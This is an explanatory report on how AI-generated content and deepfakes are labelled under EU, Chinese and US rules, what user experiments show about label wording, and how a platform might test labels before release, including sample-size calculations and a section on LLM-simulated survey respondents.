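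Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. AI systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

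The European Commission published the final code and three free icons on 10 June. Using the code and icons is voluntary, but disclosure is mandatory. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content*, from Luxembourg's media regulator ALIA, gives the text on two of the icons. The uses and examples below come from the Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

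| Icon | When to use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **"AI"** | AI was involved, or the publisher is adding its own text | A deepfake video with "voices generated with" written before the icon |
| **"AI + GENERATED"** | AI made everything, apart from a person's prompt | A generated video of politicians |
| **"AI + MODIFIED"** | AI changed part of something a person had made, turning it into a deepfake | A politician's face swapped into a real photograph; a photograph of an empty flat that AI has furnished |

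The word "MODIFIED" in the label "AI + MODIFIED" distinguishes pictures edited with AI from those AI generated, a distinction that Meta moved into a menu. The label doesn't show what AI changed, so a photo of a flat with added furniture gets the same label as a face swap. The code encourages publishers to add a second layer describing the change, such as a note that AI altered a face. Most people will see only "AI + MODIFIED" unless they open these second layers more often than they seem to open Meta's menu.

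All three are process labels, but the law requires one only if the picture would falsely appear authentic. A correctly applied label is therefore evidence that the picture could mislead, though readers would not learn this from the wording alone. The claim accompanying a labeled picture may still be true. An AI picture of the protest in Times Square could meet the legal definition even though a protest took place.

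The duty also falls on whoever uses the AI system. The code encourages platforms to give these users a way to label their content, but labeling still relies on users to disclose their use of AI, and some may not.

#### What the user tests covered

The European Commission says that "performance improved across all measures" when a text label such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon. The tests, held in several member states, measured perceived authenticity, trust, and whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icon. People noticed all the designs well, but designs with text scored significantly higher on noticing and clarity. Participants also said that explicit text made the nature of the content less ambiguous.

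This supports adding a word, and it fits the survey evidence that people interpret different terms differently. But the Commission's summary omits the sample size, the countries and the tasks, so readers cannot judge whether the improvement was large. According to the code, the method and findings will be published in full. It is also unclear what counts as better performance on perceived authenticity. An effective label should presumably make a deepfake seem less authentic, but it should perhaps let a lightly altered photograph still seem mostly authentic.

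The summary does not cover unlabelled images or belief in the claims posted with labelled ones. The omission of unlabelled images is unfortunate, because AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had warned the code's drafters in its written contribution that a missing label might mislead people into thinking a human had made the content. AlgoSoc also suggested a quality label explaining how AI had been used and what safeguards were in place, and called for user testing before release.

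Szczesna (2026), in *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, writes that the icon alone made almost no difference to how people perceived content. The Commission's account does not support this, because the Commission reported that text improved on the icon but not how well the icon worked by itself.

The code keeps the English letters "AI" in every country unless national language law prevents it, although French, Spanish and Italian speakers abbreviate the term as "IA". Most of them have surely seen "AI" by now, but the summary of the tests names no countries, so readers can't tell from it how well the icon works for those who haven't.

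#### China's required words

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, prescribe the wording more strictly. A visible text label must include a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised", along with either "AI" or the full Chinese term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*. Using the full term avoids the ambiguity of *rengong* alone.

The rules also make the wording depend on the evidence. A platform tells viewers that content is AI-generated if the file's metadata identifies it as such, that it may be AI-generated if only the person posting it says so, and that it is suspected to be AI-generated if only the platform's own checks indicate it. This conveys uncertainty honestly, but the experiments by Gong and colleagues suggest that "suspected" labels may deter viewers.

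### Political advertisements in the United States

American states have written some of the most specific labels, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested two of them in 2024. Michigan's label, required only on deceptive uses of AI, says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows words or actions that never happened. Florida's, required on all uses, says that all or part of the video was made with generative AI.

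Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes a study in which about 1,000 people each watched two advertisements for invented candidates in county elections. The advertisements carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or no label. Some candidates seemed to be Republicans, some Democrats, and some had no clear party. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the advertisement was, and said whether they would share, like or flag it.

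The labels slightly lowered ratings of the candidate who had used AI and of the advertisement's accuracy. When an attack advertisement had no label, people rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label lowered their rating of the attacker but did not change their rating of the target. Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the research, told Hendrix (2024), in *Three Perspectives on Generative AI in Elections*, that the labels lowered ratings of candidates from the viewer's own party but not of those from the other party, which his team had not expected. The likely reason is that people already rated opposing candidates so low that their scores had little room to fall.

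The clearest difference between the wordings was in what people thought had been done to the video. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen explained that people who saw Michigan's label, or no label, generally guessed ordinary video editing. People did not assume AI unless the label mentioned it. This agrees with the nine-term survey's finding on "manipulated". Brennen did not say in either interview which label hurt a candidate more, so the experiment does not rank them on belief.

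Michigan's text is also one of the few labels with an explicit statement that the depicted speech or conduct did not occur, so viewers need not infer this from the word "AI". Whoever applies such a label has to know that the event did not happen, and a campaign has to admit this in its own advertisement. If labels hurt the candidates who use them, honest campaigns will be at a disadvantage to dishonest ones that leave them out.

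As many as 37% of participants could not recall any wording about AI, which may partly explain the small effects. But some of them may have read their label carefully, since Michigan's label contains no reference to AI.

Participants were least supportive of labelling only deceptive uses, the approach most states had taken. People in the focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues also came to prefer labels on every AI image. In both cases the more popular rule puts labels on many harmless items, which makes a label weaker evidence of deception.

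Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a later study by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. The study used two versions of an advertisement for a mock mayoral candidate, one with AI used for his voice and facial expressions and one made without AI. Viewers saw them with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", which was wrong for the version made without AI, and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

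Approval dropped sharply when the label appeared, and viewers became more distrustful even of the advertisement with no AI in it. They also paid closer attention. Large type measurably reduced trust, while many viewers missed the label in small type, so a state can change a label's effect a good deal by changing only its type size. The consultants who paid for the study have an interest in lighter rules. Because the label combines "manipulated" with "generated", the study also cannot show which word lowered approval and trust.

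More than 30 US states had laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, up from about 20 in the autumn of 2024, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). There was still no federal rule, and courts had overturned laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire.

### Evidence from feeds and over time

Most evidence from realistic settings is about likes and shares, because engagement is easier to measure on a platform than belief. Freya Seeger, Wessel and Christiane Lehrer ran two online experiments with almost 700 people, who saw the same posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table shows how many percentage points emotional engagement fell compared with the human-created label, as Sørensen reports it.

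| Label | Emotional posts | Informative posts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-enhanced** | −24 | −13 |
| **AI-generated** | −46 | −27 |

For the emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the label "AI-enhanced" reduced engagement about half as much as "AI-generated" did. When people saw the label only after the post, the drop for "AI-enhanced" shrank by about 13 points, but the drop for "AI-generated" did not change.

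These drops are far larger than the ones in experiments on misleading news images. People may care more about whether a human is behind a personal moment than behind a political picture. The posts were also compared with ones explicitly labelled as human-created, and that label may itself have raised engagement. Either way, the results give creators a motive to describe a generated picture as "enhanced" or "modified", and a platform that relies on self-disclosure will find that hard to police.

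Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* summarises research that combined eight experiments with an analysis of a million TikTok posts and found that people engage less with posts they know were made with AI. The experiments are better evidence than the TikTok data that this knowledge causes the drop, because labelled and unlabelled TikTok posts also differ in content, creator and follower count. Some of those differences will affect engagement regardless of the label.

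A change in a platform's labelling rules can also distort measurements of a label's effect. Suppose a platform labels 100 generated images, which 4% of viewers like, and 300 retouched photographs, which 10% like. If each image has the same number of viewers, the average for labelled images is 8.5%. The platform then stops labelling the photographs, as Meta did in September 2024, and the average falls to 4%. The label now appears to put off far more people, although viewers' behaviour has not changed.

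YouTube's update in May 2026 would be just as hard to interpret, because the company moved the label and introduced new automatic detection at the same time. Recommendation systems add to the difficulty. If a label makes the first viewers scroll past, a system that promotes popular videos may show the video to a smaller or different audience, even if, as YouTube says, a disclosure label alone does not affect its recommendations.

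Meta's change in July 2024 came much closer to a fair test of wording, because Meta changed the label's words but kept the rule for applying it. Meta could compare that month's change in engagement for labelled posts with the change for unlabelled ones. But the photographers' protests might have influenced what people thought of the label. The comparison would also measure only what people clicked, so it could not distinguish someone who was fooled by a picture from someone who stopped believing it but shared it as a joke.

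Researchers do not yet know how long any effect of labels lasts. Szczesna mentions a 2026 longitudinal study in which AI labels had significantly less influence on sharing after 18 days. She gives no author, title or sample size, so readers cannot check the claim, and it is not a sound basis for platform policy. People may well get used to labels. If they stop noticing them, the labels become useless as information, but if they still notice them and simply stop minding, the labels can still inform them.

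A randomised trial on a live platform would avoid most of these problems. In January 2026, researchers at Hunan University registered one, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, to compare labelling regimes on a major knowledge-sharing platform from the end of January to the end of April. They planned to measure perceived credibility as well as engagement. The registration contains no results, and much of the labelled content may be text rather than images because the platform is for sharing knowledge.

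## How to test a label's wording before release

Meta learned that its "Made with AI" label upset photographers only after putting it on their pictures. A test on a few hundred people, including some who retouch photographs, would probably have revealed the problem within weeks.

In their 2023 brief, Wittenberg and colleagues told platforms and policymakers to decide what a label is for before designing it, to consider what viewers will infer about unlabelled posts, and to evaluate labels across media formats, countries and groups of people. In AlgoSoc's comments on the draft EU code, Miotto and Helberger said that user tests should check whether people notice icons and text, understand them and respond as intended. Leibowicz wants companies that build or distribute AI media to share more data on how labels affect audiences. None of them sets out a full testing procedure. The table arranges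 their advice into five steps and marks which parts are inferred from the experiments.

| Step | What published guidance recommends | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| **1. State the aim** | Choosing the aim before the design | Setting numerical pass marks |
| **2. Test comprehension in each language** | Testing with users, across countries | Asking what a missing label means |
| **3. Run a randomised experiment in a mock feed** | Using a realistic feed with misleading and harmless content | The exact design and sample sizes |
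| **4. Run a limited live trial** | Studying labels in the field | Keeping an unlabelled comparison group |
| **5. Keep measuring after release** | Tracking effects over time and sharing data | Keeping a small comparison group permanently |

### The aim and the pass marks

A label's aim has to be specific enough that a test can show whether the label meets it. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2025), in *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2*, asked whether the EU's disclosure rule should flag AI content, warn people about it or empower them, because people need different information for each. A short standard label may be enough to flag an image, but people deciding whether to trust the image also need to know what AI did and whether and how anyone checked the result.

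A platform with the process goal might require 70% of viewers to recognise a labelled image as AI-generated, while allowing belief in true claims to fall by no more than two percentage points. A platform with the harm goal might require belief in false claims to fall by at least five percentage points more than belief in true ones. These numbers are only examples, but a platform should write down its own before it sees any results. Otherwise it can call almost any label a success, by treating a fall in belief in all claims as progress against misinformation, or no change in belief as evidence that the label informs people without interfering.

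### Comprehension in each language

A platform needs to reverse the nine-term study's task by showing people a label under a picture and asking what it means. The question should be open at first, because a list of options suggests answers. Participants can then choose from a list: AI made the whole picture, AI changed part of it, the pictured event did not happen, the claim is false, or somebody has checked the post. They should then see a post without a label and say what they think the missing label means.

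Each question needs a right answer. *Unspectacular Feed* asked viewers whether they understood the difference between content its creator had declared and content that software had flagged, but people can sincerely say they do and still be wrong.

Testing each wording on about 385 people in each language would give a margin of error of five percentage points. Native speakers should write the candidate wordings, since a translator working from English could easily choose a term like *rengong*. Some participants should use screen readers.

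### A mock feed with three questions

For the experiment, the platform could take the wordings that people understood best, perhaps three, and randomly assign each participant to a feed with one of those labels or none. The study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues is a good template for the feed. They used six posts for each combination of image and claim, and settled on a total of 24 after early tests with colleagues suggested that many more would be monotonous.

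In each labelled feed, a third of the AI images, chosen at random for each participant, should have no label. Some people will then see a given image with a label, some will see it unlabelled among labelled posts, and others will see it in a feed with no labels. Comparing the last two groups shows whether the missing label made the image more convincing, which the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not establish.

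A missing label can affect people only after they have seen some labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues planned to put a labelled image among the first three posts, but used a fully random order because of technical limits and lack of time. Starting every labelled feed with two labelled posts that do not count towards the results would ensure that people see labels first. The no-label feed would start with the same two posts, unlabelled.

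Leaving a third of AI images unlabelled in the test roughly matches the 61% labelling rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured, but a platform should use its own rate. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a simple way to find it. Its author made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, posted them on five platforms and checked which got labels. In the test, the platform should also mislabel photographs about as often as its software does. At 2%, roughly a fifth of people who see 12 photographs would see at least one wrong label.

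Participants should answer separate questions about whether AI was used to make the image, whether the pictured event happened and whether the claim is true. The posts about Venezuela show why all three questions are needed.

| Post | Did someone use AI? | Did the pictured scene happen? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI image of soldiers leading Maduro from an aircraft, "US forces have captured Maduro"** | Yes | No | Yes |
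| **AI image of Chávez's mausoleum in ruins, "US forces bombed it"** | Yes | No | No |
| **Photograph of agents escorting Maduro to court, with an accurate caption** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Photograph of Saddam Hussein's capture, passed off as Maduro's** | No | Yes, in 2003 | No |

A good process label would make answers in the first two columns more accurate without making answers in the third less accurate. It would be better for each participant to answer only one kind of question, because three questions on each of 24 posts would be exhausting, and a question about AI would make people look for AI in every later post.

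A separate group of participants should say whether they would share each post, without rating its truth. Wittenberg and colleagues could ask the same people both questions, with sharing first, because each person saw only one post. In a longer feed, asking whether one post is true might affect whether people would share the next.

### How many people the experiment needs

The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size, with one answer per person, is:

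n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

| Comparison | Effect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| **"AI-Generated" with no label** | 0.14 | About 800 |
| **"Manipulated" with "AI-Generated"** | 0.13 | About 930 |
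| **Unlabelled images among labels with the same images in a no-label feed** | 0.057 | About 4,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes a sample four times as large. The spillover that Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated therefore needs by far the largest sample to detect. They calculated their sample size for an effect of 15 percentage points, but the rise they found was about two points.

Basing a test's sample size on a published effect is also risky, because the true effect may be much smaller. The confidence interval for the 0.13 SD difference between wordings extends down to 0.02 SD, and detecting a difference that small would take about 39,000 people per group. A platform should instead decide on the smallest difference that would change its choice of label and recruit enough people to detect it. Testing three wordings and a no-label feed against each other involves six comparisons,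 and correcting for false positives across all six raises the number of people needed per group from 930 to about 1,430.

#### Several posts per person

Asking each person about several posts reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because a generally trusting person tends to give high ratings to every post. If each person rates m posts and r is the correlation between one person's ratings, the formula becomes:

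n per group = (15.7 ÷ d²) × (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

A labelled feed with 24 posts that count and four unlabelled AI images has 16 unlabelled posts altogether. If r is 0.2, a figure invented for this example, the last factor is (1 + 15 × 0.2) ÷ 16, or one quarter. The sample needed to measure the spillover then falls from about 4,800 per group to about 1,200. Adding more posts to the feed could not reduce it below about 970.

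Researchers testing three wordings can combine the labelled groups when they measure spillover. Four groups of about 800 people each would then be enough to measure it and to compare the wordings, at least for one of the questions.

Adding participants cannot make up for having too few posts. If a label's effect typically varies by 0.1 SD from one post to the next, a test needs at least 25 unlabelled posts to detect an average spillover of 0.057 SD across posts of that kind, even with unlimited participants. Testers can avoid this problem by preparing a pool of perhaps 100 posts and drawing each person's feed from it at random.

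### The same label in two feeds

To decide whether a label helps overall, a platform has to multiply the label's effect on each kind of post by the number of posts of that kind in its own feed.

The table does this for two invented feeds of 10,000 posts, with one person judging each claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured the rise of 2.8 percentage points for false claims with AI images. The other three changes are assumptions.

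| Image and claim | Change in accuracy | Posts in first feed | Change in correct judgements | Posts in second feed | Change in correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI image, false claim** | +2.8 points | 500 | +14 | 2,500 | +70 |
| **AI image, true claim** | −4 points | 2,500 | −100 | 500 | −20 |
| **Human-made image, false claim** | −2 points | 1,400 | −28 | 1,400 | −28 |
| **Human-made image, true claim** | 0 | 5,600 | 0 | 5,600 | 0 |
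| **Total** | | 10,000 | **−114** | 10,000 | **+22** |

The same label with the same effects leads to 114 fewer correct judgements in the first feed and 22 more in the second. The only difference is that most AI images accompany true claims in the first feed and false claims in the second. On these assumptions, the label helps only if more than about 73% of the claims posted with AI images are false. That share might be realistic during a war or a disaster, but it seems unlikely on an ordinary day.

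The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed changes. Rough estimates from the same experiment are a loss of about five points for true claims with AI images and four for false claims with photographs. With those figures, the label would reduce the number of correct judgements by 167 in the first feed and by 11 even in the second.

The zero in the fourth row matters even more because it applies to 5,600 posts. The experiment could have missed a rise of up to about three points in that row, and a rise of just over two would cancel the loss in the first feed. So although the platform worries least about ordinary photographs with true claims, it needs the most precise estimate for them.

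#### Weighting mistakes by harm

In the first feed, the label prevents 14 mistakes about AI fakes but causes 28 about misused photographs, so people believe more falsehoods as well as fewer truths. Giving more weight to belief in falsehoods than to doubt about truths therefore does not justify the label. It does more good than harm only if believing an AI fake is more than nine times as harmful as any other mistake. In the second feed, the label helps unless wrongly doubting a true claim is more than about twice as harmful as believing a false one.

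Nobody can derive such weights from an experiment, so a platform should choose them before seeing the results, publish them, and report the unweighted total too. Weights could also differ by subject, since a false evacuation notice can do much more harm than a false story about a celebrity.

The platform can learn what its feed contains by asking fact-checkers to classify the posts in a random sample of views, which gives more weight to posts that many people see. About 385 AI images with checkable claims are enough to estimate the share of those claims that are false to within five percentage points, though AI fakes that the checkers miss would distort the estimate. Many AI images make no claim and should be counted separately. The platform should repeat the sampling during an election or a crisis, when the mix may change completely.

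### A limited live trial

In a live trial, the platform would show the new label to one small random group of users and not to another. It would need the second group to separate the label's effect from the effects of that week's news or a change in its recommendation system.

The trial should randomly choose which users see the label, rather than which posts carry it. If posts were randomized, everyone would see labelled and unlabelled AI images together, and any implied authenticity effect would widen the gap in belief between them and exaggerate the label's effect. The 2023 brief also advises that a process label should probably not affect how a platform ranks a post. Following that advice during the trial would help keep the audiences comparable.

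Clicks and shares do not show what people believe, so the platform also needs to ask some users a short question after they see a post. If only 2% answer, it needs to ask roughly 240,000 users in each group to get 4,800 answers. A large platform could do that in a day. It should also check that people are equally likely to answer with and without the label.

Where the law requires a platform to show a notice, as in China, the platform can only compare lawful wordings with each other. Elsewhere, it should not hide disclosures that users add to meet a legal duty. It should keep fact-checkers' labels in place for everyone and decide in advance which emergencies would end the trial.

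### Measurement after release

The 2023 brief warns that people may gradually stop noticing labels, and that conspicuous labels may make AI content and misinformation seem normal by suggesting that both are everywhere. To detect the first problem, the platform could permanently withhold the label from a small group, perhaps 1% of users, and check whether the label's effect shrinks from one quarter to the next. To look for the second, it could ask users with and without the label to estimate how much of what they see is AI-generated.

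A platform should also repeat the comprehension test every year and after any change to its labelling rules, such as the one Meta made in September 2024, because the same words may then mean something different to viewers.

### Cost, delay and results that date

Paying four groups of 800 people to test a label would cost about £9,200 at the rate Höltervennhoff and colleagues used, which was £2.86 per participant for judging 24 posts. Repeating the test for all three questions and for sharing would bring the total to about £37,000 per language, before panel fees, staff and fact-checking. That is a trivial amount for Meta or YouTube, but not for a small forum. A small forum could reasonably adopt wording that a larger company has tested, provided the company publishes its results.

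Leibowicz and Wardle acknowledged in *Partnership on AI & First Draft begin investigating labels for manipulated media* that rigorous academic studies can take up to two years to appear, while platforms have to act quickly. Writing and review take up most of that time. Pawelczyk and colleagues recruited all their participants in ten days. Wittenberg and colleagues ran their second experiment in December 2023 and published it in May 2025. A platform facing a legal deadline can start with a plain label that mentions AI and test alternatives while that label is in use. Leibowicz and Wardle's warning about "scattered, hasty deployment" applies mainly to companies that never do the testing.

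Survey participants probably read labels more carefully than people scrolling through a real feed, so the mock feed is better for rejecting a wording than for approving one. If people misread a label when they are paying attention, they will probably misread it while scrolling too. A wording that passes still needs the live trial, which is more realistic but offers much less control over what people see.

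Test results can go out of date. Wittenberg and colleagues ran their experiments when many Americans were unfamiliar with generative AI, and they acknowledge that people may later distinguish more clearly between labels. The platform therefore has good reason to keep the test posts and questions so that it can rerun the test cheaply. It should replace any fakes that have since become famous, because people would recognise those without a label.

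### Simulated respondents as a pilot

AI models can answer a draft survey as invented people, at a fraction of the cost of recruiting real ones. *UnexpectedParrots* (October 2026) describes a tool that uses 50 such characters to find faults in the questions, without measuring how well their answers match those of real people. The tool checks the reasoning the model writes before each answer for signs that characters understand the same question differently.

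The paper's test case was the survey about AI labels and labelling errors. One question was how often people had come across AI content in the past month. Characters who knew little about AI tended to answer "rarely" or "not sure" because they doubted they would recognise it, while those who knew a lot answered "often". The question did not separate how much AI content people see from how much they notice, an easy mistake to make in a survey about labels.

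The tool listed 82 possible faults in the survey, compared with 34 from an AI model that read the survey without simulation. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3, and the average was 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for the model and 1.53 for a pilot with six people. The tool found 49 important faults that the model missed, and missed 11 that the model found.

These results are promising, but the researchers were rating their own tool, and six paid volunteers are a weak standard for human pilots. The tool also wrote its criticisms with a newer version of Claude than the model it was compared with, so simulation may not explain all of its advantage. Researchers who used the tool for their own studies in India and Ethiopia found some of the characters outdated or ignorant of local conditions, so simulation may be least reliable in the places where designers most need help with a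 label's wording.

Predicting people's answers is harder than criticising questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 Baltimore-area residents from real people's earlier answers. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), but it was poor at predicting which questions would divide opinion (0.31). Its answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for real people. A platform that used the simulated variance to plan an experiment would recruit 40% too few participants.

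Choosing a label requires predicting how its wording will change people's answers, and the accuracy of simulated answers depends on the language model used. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used three models to simulate an experiment in which 522 people rated headlines with or without AI-generated credibility labels. All three correctly predicted the direction of the effect. The labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% in GPT-5.2's ratings and 16.8% in a small Llama model's. By a rough conversion, someone who planned a test using the Llama result would recruit about 20 people per group when they needed about 1,300.

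A platform cannot identify a good simulation by how realistic its answers look. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulations with known results on climate attitudes and behaviour. The realism of a simulation's answers only weakly predicted whether it had estimated an effect correctly, and choosing prompts that produced realistic answers could make the estimates worse.

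For now, simulated respondents are useful for finding confusing questions before a human pilot, but not for choosing between two labels whose effects may differ by 0.13 SD. To learn whether to rely on them more, a platform could follow Bafna and colleagues' method and register the simulation's ranking of the candidate wordings before running the human experiment, then compare that ranking with the human results. The extra cost would be small, and after doing this for several labels and languages, the platform would know whether simulation can at least eliminate the worst candidates.
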